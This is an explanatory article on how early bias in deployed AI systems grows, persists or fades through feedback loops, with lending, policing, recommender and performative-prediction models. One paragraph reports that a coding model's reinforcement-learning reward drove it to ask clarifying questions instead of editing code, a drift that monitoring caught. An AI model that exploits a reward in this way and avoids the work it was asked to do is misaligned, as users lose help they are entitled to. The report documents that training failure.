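# How Early Bias in a Deployed AI System Compounds and Becomes Hard to Trace

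## How a deployed system learns from its own decisions

A deployed AI system is one that an organisation uses on real cases, such as scoring loan applications for a bank, picking the next clip on a video site or answering a shop's customers. Many such systems keep learning after release, partly from records of their own earlier output. A lender's model, for instance, learns about repayment from loans that an earlier version approved. If that version misjudged some group of people, the error affects which data the lender collects next. The error may then grow, persist or fade, and after a few years the records may no longer show how it began.

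*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) quotes the European Commission's definition of algorithmic bias: "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". Deman distinguishes bias from discrimination, which in law is unequal treatment on protected grounds, such as race or gender, without an objective justification. Researchers also use "bias" for systematic errors that favour no group of people, such as an assistant's tendency towards long answers.

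An early skew is a departure from accurate or fair treatment that begins near the start of deployment. It can come from old data, a wrong assumption, the habits of the first users, or chance. For example, a hypothetical lender makes fifty loans in one district in its first year. Over the long run, 8 per cent of such borrowers default, so four defaults would be typical, but six borrowers default. The lender fits its model to these loans, and the model estimates the district's risk at 12 per cent, which is four percentage points too high. This skew is due to chance, not prejudice or faulty code.

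What happens to those four points depends on whether the lender has a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect the data that shape its later outputs. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers a narrower version of this. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs ...". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's third annex apply from 2 December 2027.

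### How past interactions reach later decisions

The most familiar route is periodic retraining, in which developers fit a model again on newer data that may include the results of its own past decisions. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the American lending company Upstart updates its model through the year, and by the end of 2025 its training data covered more than 100 million repayment events.

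Some developers now update their models almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how this works for Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor. The developers collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, convert the users' responses into reward signals, adjust the model's weights to earn more reward, test the result and release it. The process takes about five hours, so each new version is trained on reactions to a version only hours old.

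A feedback loop can also run without any retraining. A shop that ranks products by past sales uses a fixed rule, but the top position brings a product more sales, which help keep it at the top. Whichever product led in the first week therefore has an advantage that is weak evidence of its quality.

Language models can have persistent memory, meaning stored records of past conversations or actions that the model retrieves in later ones. In the usual workflow, which *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes, software encodes past interactions in a database, then retrieves relevant fragments as context for a new response. The model's weights need not change. If a user once presented a prejudice as personal history, the software may later retrieve it as ordinary background, and a filter that looks for overt unfairness in the current exchange would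 not detect it.

### Five feedback loops at one lender

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these arrangements using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how connected processes evolve. It breaks an automated decision into steps. An applicant has real circumstances, which the lender cannot see, and recorded features such as a credit score, which it can. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. In the simplest form, given in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), the rule approves an applicant if the prediction exceeds a fixed threshold and rejects them otherwise. If the invented lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, its unlucky district, at 88 per cent, gets no loans. Later, the lender sees whether the people who got loans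 repaid them.

A system is an open loop if its decision has no effect on any earlier step, and a closed loop, or feedback loop, if it does. Pagan and colleagues name five types of feedback loop, each after the step that the decision affects.

Once the lender has turned down most of the district for a year, people there get discouraged and stop applying. In this sampling feedback loop, the lender loses information about them before its model makes any prediction. Pagan and colleagues also give the example of voice assistants. Speakers whose accents the software handles badly stop using it, so the developer collects speech from the native speakers who remain, and the next version can be even worse for those who left.

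A lender's decision also changes the applicant. A driver who gets a loan to repair a van can keep a delivery job, but if the lender refuses, the driver may lose the job and really be a worse risk a year later. This individual feedback loop is hard to deal with because the data can be entirely accurate. One unlucky event in the past can be enough on its own to put a person at a disadvantage.

The feature feedback loop changes the recorded data about a person but not the person's real circumstances. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, but an applicant without a loan has no such chance to change their score. This loop can reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose records at first understated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. As clicks updated the records, the understatement shrank to roughly zero over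 50,000 steps.

In an outcome feedback loop, a model's prediction affects the outcome it is later retrained on. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges more for the loan, and the extra cost can cause the default. Once that default enters the training data, it appears to confirm the model's prediction. Fybish and Susnjak call this loop self-fulfilling and contrast it with a self-negating loop, in which the response to a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. For example, a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, so the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well. A model retrained on that outcome may underestimate the risk for the next patient, who may then not get the care.

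In the model feedback loop, the decision determines what enters the training data. A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to, a condition researchers call selective labels. If repayment data arrived regardless of the lender's decision, the lender could keep retraining its model without creating this loop. At the end of 2025, Upstart partly addressed the problem by matching past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere, to cover people it "historically did not approve or win". It reports an accuracy gain more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. This weakens the loop but does not eliminate it, because applicants whom every lender refused still have no repayment record.

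All five loops can run at once in lending, and applicants may also react by opening extra credit lines to look safer without becoming safer. But each loop depends on a causal claim about a particular market, such as that refusals discourage applicants or that high rates cause defaults, and that claim could turn out to be false.

### Four courses that a skew can take

*Recital 67* of the EU's AI Act describes biases that tend to grow gradually, but Pagan and colleagues concluded that feedback loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias. Four versions of the invented lender show how much the results can vary. All four start from the same unlucky fifty loans, and each round is one year. The skew is the model's estimate of default risk minus 8 per cent, the rate at which the district's borrowers would default at the standard interest rate. Chance plays no part after the first year.

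| Course of the skew | What the lender does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | New repayment records per year after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Keeps lending, never retrains | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| Compounding | Charges the district more, retrains on the latest year's loans | 4 | 5 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 50 |
| Locked in | Refuses the whole district | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
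| Self-correcting | Lends at the standard rate, retrains on all loans so far | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 50 |

Self-correction is the shrinking of an early skew as more data arrive. In the table, the skew shrinks only by dilution. The first year's two surplus defaults are averaged over fifty more loans each year, so after *n* rounds the skew is 4/*n* percentage points.

A skew compounds when the feedback loop makes it grow from one round of decisions to the next. The numbers here are based on the assumption that each point of overestimated risk raises the interest rate enough to cause 1.25 points of extra default, which the next model then counts as part of the district's normal risk. Each year's skew is therefore 1.25 times the last. If each point caused only half a point of extra default, the same lender's skew would halve every year, to 2, then 1, then 0.5, even with the loop in place. An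 observer learns very little from finding a loop until someone measures its strength. Growth can also stop, and in simulations by Pagan and colleagues the systems often settled at a stable level, which was sometimes badly biased.

The constant and locked-in rows have identical skews and differ only in the last column. The constant lender has evidence of its mistake but does not use it, so it needs to retrain. Lock-in is the persistence of a skew because the system no longer gathers the data that would correct it. The locked-in lender could therefore retrain every night on the same fifty loans and get 12 per cent each time. It needs exploration, which means deliberately making some decisions that the current model does not favour in order to learn their outcomes. Random variation sometimes provides this data by accident. When Pagan and colleagues simulated the model feedback loop, predictions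 for the less-favoured group stayed poor for a long time, then slowly improved because random variation let a few of its members past the threshold.

Something close to compounding occurred in Composer's training, where repeated updates turned a wrong assumption in the scoring into a trend. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits to users' code, and it incurred no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues report that the reward never began to discourage this habit, and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

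Most well-known examples of algorithmic bias do not show that the bias compounded. Baumann lists several, including COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. This is strong evidence of bias at one time, but showing that the bias grew would require a second measurement. Arrests feed later crime data, but the existence of this feedback loop does not show that the bias increased.

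Bias may not spread even when a feedback loop could carry it. *Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether a biased evaluator's preferences pass to later agents through an AI agent's stored memories. A bias towards length spread this way in older models, but a bias towards authority did not in any of the controlled experiments that the researchers repeated with different random seeds.

### Four questions for any piece of evidence

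To show that a system was skewed early on, someone must have measured it near its start or be able to reconstruct its state at that time. A lopsided result can arise without any initial imbalance. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform began with 496 users from one group and 504 from a second group that was less interested in the featured item. Users without a recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share. After 10,000 steps, the second group had only 89 of the 1,000 users. The rules for departure and replacement produced this shortage.

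A single audit can't show whether the skew grew or persisted, because it corresponds to one cell of the table, and in round 1 every row has the same number. The measurements also have to continue long enough, since the effects of a feedback loop may appear only after a model has been in use for some time (Fybish and Susnjak).

A rise in a district's default rate may come from the feedback loop or from something else, such as a factory closing. The clearest way to tell is to use an independent baseline, a comparison group in which the feedback loop is switched off. But a baseline can be less independent than it looks. For its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart compared its model with a "traditional" one that it had trained on loans made through its own platform. Any gaps that Upstart's past approvals left in those loans are therefore also in the comparison model's training data.

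By round 5, the compounding lender can find that the district's borrowers default at almost the rate its model predicts, so the usual accuracy check would pass. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) makes the general point that the model feedback loop can distort the test data as well as the training data. To discover the mistake, an investigator would need the interest rates the lender charged each year, the successive versions of the model, and the records of the first fifty loans, including the two surplus defaults.

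## Mathematical models of self-reinforcing choices

The invented lender's skew compounded in one version and halved every year in another. The two versions differed only in the assumed number of extra defaults caused by each point of overestimated risk. Mathematical models make such assumptions explicit and let us derive their consequences. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but only data can show whether a particular lender or police force meets them.

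### The Pólya urn

The simplest of these models is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The colours could stand for two equally good products, where each sale makes the next sale of the same product more likely. The Music Lab experiment tested this effect on real listeners.

Suppose the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw will be red with probability 2/3. As the draws continue, the share of red settles at a random level. That level follows a beta distribution, a probability curve on the range from 0 to 1, whose shape depends only on the current number of balls of each colour. For two red and one blue, the probability that the final share of red is below *x* is *x*². Red therefore ends in the minority with probability (1/2)²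 = 1/4 and in the majority with probability 3/4. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one blue. The probability that the final share is below *x* is then *x*⁴, so red ends in the majority with probability 15/16.

It may look as if the urn enlarges early luck, but on average it doesn't. With two red balls and one blue, the share of red is 2/3. The next draw raises it to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3. The expected share after the draw is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, exactly as before. The same is true for any *r* red balls among *n*:

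(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*

No draw changes the share of red on average, so the expected final share equals the current one. A single urn can still drift far from that value, mostly in the first few draws. The first draw moves the share by 17 percentage points, and the hundredth moves it by less than one.

### Reinforcement that is stronger than proportional

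This balance exists only because the odds of drawing a colour are exactly proportional to its count. A shop that ranks products by sales might upset it, since the top position can attract more than a proportional share of buyers. If the odds instead follow the square of each colour's count, two red balls and one blue give odds of 4 to 1 for red rather than 2 to 1, and a single draw raises red's expected share from 66.7 to 70 per cent. Odds that follow the square root of the count lower red's expected share.

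| Odds of drawing a colour follow | Chance that the next draw is red | Expected share of red after it | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of its count | 58.6% | 64.6% | Equal shares |
| Its count | 66.7% | 66.7% | A random share |
| The square of its count | 80% | 70% | One colour takes every draw after some point |

To see why squared odds produce a single winner, imagine that each colour has its own timer. A colour with *k* balls waits a random time, 1/*k*² on average, before it gains another. If the remaining wait never depends on how long the colour has already waited, each colour's chance of gaining the next ball follows the squared odds exactly. Red's average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65, so red would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time. Blue would too, but the two colours won't finish at the same moment. When the first finishes,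 the other has a finite number of balls and never gets another. Under the proportional rule, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, so neither colour ever finishes and both keep gaining balls.

Starting from two red balls and one blue, red has about an 88 per cent chance of becoming the sole winner under the squared rule. Under the proportional rule, the same early lead gives red a 75 per cent chance, and only of a majority.

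### Patrols that record only the crime they find

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses an urn to model software that decides where police patrol. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the software draws a ball from the urn, and its colour determines which area the officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds a ball of that colour. Crime in the other area adds no ball, because nobody is there to record it. Pagan and colleagues use patrol data as an example of the model feedback loop.

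The assumptions favor the software. The officer finds crime at the true rate in every area they visit and has no prejudice about whom to stop or what to record. The software succeeds if each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the model is an ordinary Pólya urn, slowed by days when the officer finds nothing. Patrols should split evenly, but the final split is random and depends on the starting records. If each area starts with one record, every final split is equally likely. A long history makes the split more predictable, but not fairer. For a simulation based on Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues started two neighbourhoods with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If the true crime rates had been equal, the first neighbourhood would have kept about 62 per cent of the patrols indefinitely, give or take three points.

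Even a slight difference in crime rates changes the result. Suppose a patrol finds a crime with probability 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B. If patrols start out evenly split, B produces 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4 per cent, which is also its fair share of patrols. But the software then sends patrols to B more often, which raises B's share of new records above 52.4 per cent and leads the software to send even more patrols there. Ensign and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, B ends up with all the patrols.

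That is what happens in the limit, and a real deployment may never get near it. Suppose A starts with 60 records and B with 40. On average, whenever A's records multiply by some factor, B's multiply by that factor to the power of 1.1, the ratio of B's crime rate to A's. B therefore catches up only when A's records have multiplied by (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58. At one patrol a day, this would take roughly 180 years, and the early skew towards A would persist until then.

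Real police records also include crimes that residents report. These reports limit the runaway effect because they come in no matter where the officer is, but they don't remove the error. If the software gives both kinds of record equal weight and the true crime rates in the two areas are 10 and 20 per cent, the formula in the paper gives the second area 73 per cent of the patrols, when 67 per cent would match its share of the crime.

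Ensign and colleagues' correction leaves the software alone and filters the records that go into it. The more likely the officer was to visit an area, the larger the share of crimes found there that the filter discards. Suppose that the officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days and that both areas have a 10 per cent crime rate. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The filter drops 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, which leaves nine from each. With this change, the urn's proportions converge to the true ratio of crime rates. (Giving less weight to records from heavily patrolled areas works on the same principle and discards nothing.)

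The researchers also tried the filter in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its unfiltered predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

The filter needs a record of how likely each patrol was, and it can't correct for an area that is never patrolled. It also depends on the generous assumption that officers keep honest records. If they write down more of what they see in one area than in the other, the filter passes that error on. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in this case, and according to a column published by the American Mathematical Society, such adjustments can't fix the basic problem of predicting from crime reports. An urn model also can't show which neighbourhoods a real system would favour. In *A Comparative Simulation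 Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of Baltimore and found that extra patrols sometimes went to White neighbourhoods.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Most deployed models are more complicated than a count of balls. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The framework uses a distribution map D, which assigns to each θ a distribution D(θ) describing how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs once that model is in use. For example, a lender that charges a district high rates gets different repayment data than one that charges it standard rates. Neither lender knows the whole map, because each sees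 only the data that its own model induces.

In repeated retraining, the lender deploys a model θₜ in round *t*, collects data from D(θₜ), and chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point *z*. If G(θₜ) is the result, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model, so that θ = G(θ).

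The lender's estimate of default risk is a linear case. Suppose each point of error in this year's estimate causes *b* points of error in next year's. If *b* is 0.5, five rounds multiply the error by 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the original skew of 4 percentage points falls to about 0.1. If *b* is 1.1, five rounds multiply the error by about 1.61, and the skew grows to 6.4 points. If *b* is negative, the error changes sign each round. Traffic forecasts can behave this way, because drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy.

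For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

Each symbol on the right describes either the world's response or the shape of the loss:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. For any two models θ and θ′, W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between their parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
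- β (beta) is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ (gamma) is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point, which holds that point in place.

The proof combines the three. Two models that are one unit apart induce data at most ε apart. This difference in data changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. When the curvature is at least γ, such a change can shift the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by ρ or less:

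‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖

If ρ is below 1, two lenders with different luck in their first year but the same distribution map end up with the same model. Retraining therefore corrects an early skew of any size, though it can do so slowly. At ρ = 0.5, an error falls to 3 per cent of its original size within five rounds of retraining, but at ρ = 0.99 it may take 345 rounds. That would be 345 years for a lender that retrains once a year, and about ten weeks for Composer, the coding model that is updated about every five hours.

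The single model that retraining settles on need not be the best one available. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the model's own prediction. Let θ be the weight the model gives the feature. If the feature alone has an effect of 0.2, and each unit of θ adds another 0.2 to that effect, retraining settles at θ = 0.25. But when each model is scored on the data its own predictions help produce, the loss is lowest at θ = 0.33, because a stronger prediction pushes the coin further from even odds and makes it easier to predict. A lender in a similar position could improve its accuracy score by making some borrowers' defaults more certain.

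### When the condition fails

If ρ is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds, but retraining may still converge. The formula gives an upper limit on how far apart retraining can push two models, using the worst case for each of its three quantities. The actual sequence of models may never come near that limit.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrated this in a simulation using credit data on 18,357 people. They assumed that applicants would change three of ten recorded features, including the number of open credit lines, to look safer. In one set of runs, the lender adjusted its model by one small step each round, a method guaranteed to converge only under a stricter condition. None of the settings met that condition, but the runs with low sensitivity still converged, while those with high sensitivity diverged.

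Repeated retraining can also fail to converge because the predictions oscillate, rather than because bias grows. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a model that predicts one number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is above one half, people react so that the outcome is 0. Otherwise the outcome is 1. No stable model exists in this setting, and a developer who always retrains on the latest outcome gets the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1 without end.

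The cause is the jump at one half, and such jumps are common. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. A tiny change in the model can therefore move a student across the cutoff and greatly change the outcome, so no finite ε bounds the response. The invented lender's 90 per cent rule has the same property, as do many real lending and benefits decisions, so the original theorem doesn't cover them.

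Farina and Perdomo propose keeping the successive models and choosing one at random for each case. They proved that this mixture becomes stable, however people respond, if the developers use a "no-regret" learning method. This means that the method's average loss ends up no higher than the best single model's in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, often meets this condition. In the example with the jump, it produces the sequence 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and gradually settles at one half.

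The result is broad, but stability is a modest property. A mixture is stable if no single replacement would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induced. A stable mixture can still treat one group badly. The locked-in lender from the first table would also look stable, since it gets the same 12 per cent each time it retrains.

### Extensions from 2026

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above ρ = 1, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard, in the worst case, as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem thought to have no efficient general solution. This is true even for a squared loss and a linear response. The result is about the difficulty of finding a stable model and doesn't imply that every system above the threshold becomes more biased.

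Mixtures avoid this difficulty but require many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) found a method in which each tenfold increase in precision adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. They also showed that if ρ is at most 1, developers can average the parameters of this mixture to get a single stable model. The number of deployments still rises with the number of parameters, and a large platform may release only a few dozen new models a year.

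A different approach is to weaken the feedback. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which the model can't change, and partly on the prediction, because the site promotes videos with high predicted watch times. Hardt calls the first part the stable signal. If *b* is the strength of the feedback and δ (delta) is a penalty on large predictions, each retraining multiplies the error by *b*/(1 + δ). With *b* = 1.1 and no penalty, the error grows by 10 per cent a round. A penalty of δ = 1.2 lowers the multiplier to 0.5, and the predictions converge to a multiple of the stable signal, however weak that signal is. The penalty makes the predictions less than half the actual watch times, but they still rank the videos in the right order.

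The ranking itself can go wrong if the feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. If two videos are of equal quality but one has *b* = 0.5 and the other has *b* = 1, with a penalty of δ = 1, Hardt's formula gives the second a final score 50 per cent higher. This gap arises and persists without any early skew, but an auditor who found it years later could easily blame the site's first users.

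Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three consecutive models. The compounding lender's first three estimates of default risk were 12, 13 and 14.25 per cent. The changes between them are 1 and 1.25, so *b* is 1.25. Retraining would leave the estimate unchanged at (13 − 1.25 × 12)/(1 − 1.25) = 8 per cent, which is the district's true default rate at the standard interest rate. The lender can calculate this without the first fifty loans. The calculation works because the response is linear, the data contain no chance variation and nothing else changes. If a factory closed between the second and third estimates, the calculation would give a wrong answer.

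All these results treat the organisation in isolation. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied several learners that affect one another's data. They put the influence of each learner on each other learner into a matrix and calculated its spectral radius, which is the factor by which the whole network amplifies a disturbance in the long run. Retraining converges if this factor is below 1. Suppose that two banks each have a multiplier of 0.6 on their own error, and that each bank's error also adds 0.6 times its size to the other's. Either bank alone would correct itself, but the network's factor is 1.2, so an audit of one bank at a time could miss the problem. For cases when the factor is above 1, they constructed particular systems in which losses keep mounting for a limited period under any decentralised learning rule, but they did not show that every such system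 fails.

### The assumptions that decide between growth, persistence and self-correction

Feedback strength matters most, but the choice of training data determines how quickly the effects appear. Here is the lender's skew in percentage points over five rounds, first if the model is retrained on the latest year's loans and then if it is retrained on all loans so far.

| Error caused per point of error | Latest year only | All years |
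|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4, 3, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 1.25 | 4, 5, 6.3, 7.8, 9.8 | 4, 4.5, 4.9, 5.2, 5.4 |

The middle row is the lender's equivalent of the Pólya urn, where each new record reflects the existing skew exactly. In the other two rows, old data slow the skew's correction in one and its growth in the other, without changing the direction. An investigator who saw the skew grow slowly might conclude that the feedback was weak when a large archive was diluting it. Old data help more when the problem is oscillation, as in the example that alternated between 0 and 1. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

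The basic theory of performative prediction also assumes that the data distribution depends only on the model currently deployed. Deploying the same model in 2027 and in 2030 must therefore produce the same distribution, whatever happened in between. This assumption fits poorly when a borrower has lost a job after being refused a loan, or when a district's residents have stopped applying. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a "stateful" version, in which the current data distribution carries over and each new model shifts it further. Replacing a biased model then doesn't immediately remove its effects, because the new model starts with the population that the old one left behind.

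Self-correction also needs enough information that the decisions don't control, such as residents' crime reports or the quality of a video. The convergence theorem for ρ < 1 assumes unlimited data in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires ρ to be below 1/2 and many data points per round, and it ensures only that the model stays close to the stable one. The invented lender makes fifty loans a year in its district. With a true default rate of 8 per cent, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by almost four percentage points, about the size of the lender's initial skew. If the lender retrains only on the latest year, it can lose the skew from its first unlucky year but pick up a new one of the same size in any later year.

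## Mathematical models of decisions whose errors go unseen

A lender sees repayment only for the loans it approves, a condition called selective labels, so one of its two possible mistakes is much harder to notice than the other. A loan to someone who can't repay shows up in its records as a default, but a refusal of someone who would have repaid looks exactly like a correct refusal. A lender that retrains on fifty new loans a year from a district gets noisy data about that district, while one that refuses everyone there gets no new repayment data at all.

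Let *X* be an applicant's recorded features, let *A* be 1 if the lender approves the loan, and let *Y* be 1 if the applicant would repay it. The lender wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of repayment among all applicants with those features. Its data show only P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 1), the chance among those it approved.

Suppose loan officers approve half of the applicants with a certain credit score, partly on the basis of interviews that nobody records. The approved half repay 92 per cent of the time, and the other half would have repaid 80 per cent of the time. A model trained only on the approved loans estimates a 92 per cent repayment rate for everyone with that score, but the true rate is 86 per cent. If the model replaces the officers and approves all of these applicants, extra defaults soon reveal the error. If the estimate had instead been too low, and below the lender's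 cutoff, the model would have refused all of them, leaving no repayment data to reveal the error.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March named this problem the hot stove effect in a 2001 paper on how organisations learn from experience. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. When people repeat what went well and drop what went badly, further experience corrects their impression of an option that seemed better than it was, but not of one that seemed worse, because they have stopped trying it.

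Suppose a group of borrowers repays 95 per cent of its loans, and a lender breaks even at 90 per cent. If each repaid loan earns $100, that break-even rate means each default costs $900, so the lender would make an average of $50 a loan on this group. The lender doesn't yet know the group is profitable, and it will drop the group if two or more of the first ten borrowers default. This rule looks sensible because eight repayments out of ten is below the break-even rate. The chance of no defaults is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 31.5 per cent. That leaves an 8.6 per cent chance that the lender abandons a profitable group and never learns of its error.

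Now suppose the lender reviews the group after every ten loans and stops lending to it once more than a tenth of the group's loans so far have defaulted. The table compares the profitable group with one that repays only 85 per cent of its loans and costs the lender $50 a loan.

| Review after | Chance that the lender has dropped the 95% group | Chance that it still lends to the 85% group |
|---|---|---|
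| 10 loans | 8.6% | 54.4% |
| 20 loans | 12.0% | 35.1% |
| 30 loans | 13.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 loans | 14.7% | 17.8% |

A lender that starts out too optimistic about the 85 per cent group keeps lending to it, and the defaults correct that optimism, so the last column falls towards zero as the loans continue. The middle column can never fall, because a dropped group is never brought back. Extra reviews only add chances to drop the group, although more than half of the risk comes in the first ten loans.

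The errors don't cancel out across lenders either. If a thousand lenders each make ten loans to the 95 per cent group and then review it once, their first records are unbiased, with repayment averaging 95 per cent. But about 86 of the lenders, whose records average 78.5 per cent, drop the group and keep their low estimates. The other 914 continue lending and eventually learn the true rate. The average estimate across all the lenders settles at 93.6 per cent. The expected estimate falls even though no lender is prejudiced and every loan record is accurate, whereas the expected share of red in the Pólya urn stayed constant.

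Denrell and March concluded more broadly that such learning creates a bias against options that are new or have variable results. Options with variable results are more likely to start badly, and a bad start is enough to make the learner stop trying them.

### The subprime trap

A lender can also neglect a group of good borrowers even if it has had no bad experience with them. In *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025) model two banks and two groups of borrowers, a racial majority and a racial minority. Loans to the two groups are equally profitable on average. The mainstream bank charges a lower interest rate than the subprime bank. In each round, borrowers from both groups apply to both banks and take the cheaper offer. Only the bank that issues a loan sees how it turns out.

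Each bank has a limit on its risk of loss, called a value-at-risk constraint. The probability that its profit in a round falls below some negative number ρ (rho) must not exceed a small percentage, usually 1 or 5 per cent. This limit takes priority over profit, so a bank may refuse loans that would make money on average.

Profit from a group follows a bell curve with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma), the square root of the variance. A larger σ means more variable results and a greater chance of a heavy loss. If we look at one group on its own and allow a 5 per cent risk, the bank can lend only if it believes that

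σ ≤ (μ − ρ)/1.645

Bouyamourn and Tolbert's full formula also includes the bank's loans to the majority. Suppose that μ is 10, ρ is −23 and the minority's true σ is 15. The threshold is then 33/1.645, or about 20, so a fully informed bank would lend. But the mainstream bank initially believes that σ is 22, so it refuses.

The subprime bank can hold the same belief and still lend, because its higher interest rate helps offset losses. If its premium is 50 per cent, μ in the formula rises to 15 and the threshold rises to about 23. Minority borrowers therefore take the expensive loans, and only the subprime bank sees their repayments.

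At the end of the round, the mainstream bank has no new results from the minority, so its belief is still 22. It therefore refuses again in the next round and in every round after that. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no bank or group of borrowers can gain by acting differently on its own. If the mainstream bank had started with a belief of 10, it would have made loans, and their results would have moved its belief towards 15.

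A regulator can get the bank to lend by covering the part of the risk that exceeds the bank's limit. In the first round, this takes a subsidy of 1.645 × 22 − 33, or about 3.2. The bank then sees the group's actual results and lowers its estimate of σ. Once the estimate is below 20, the bank can lend without help, and competition eliminates the subprime bank's premium. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that the subsidy ends after a finite time with probability 1.

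The subsidy could still have to last a long time if the bank gives its first belief a lot of weight. The paper's updating formula gives that belief the weight of a single observation, so one subsidised round would usually be enough in this example. If the belief had the weight of fifty observations, the bank would need about 23 rounds of typical results. A regulator would have to know this weight to budget for the subsidy.

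The trap also depends on the mainstream bank being unable to learn from other lenders' loans. If it had data on loans made elsewhere, like Upstart's, it could discover that the subprime bank's customers were safer than it had believed, and the trap would weaken or disappear.

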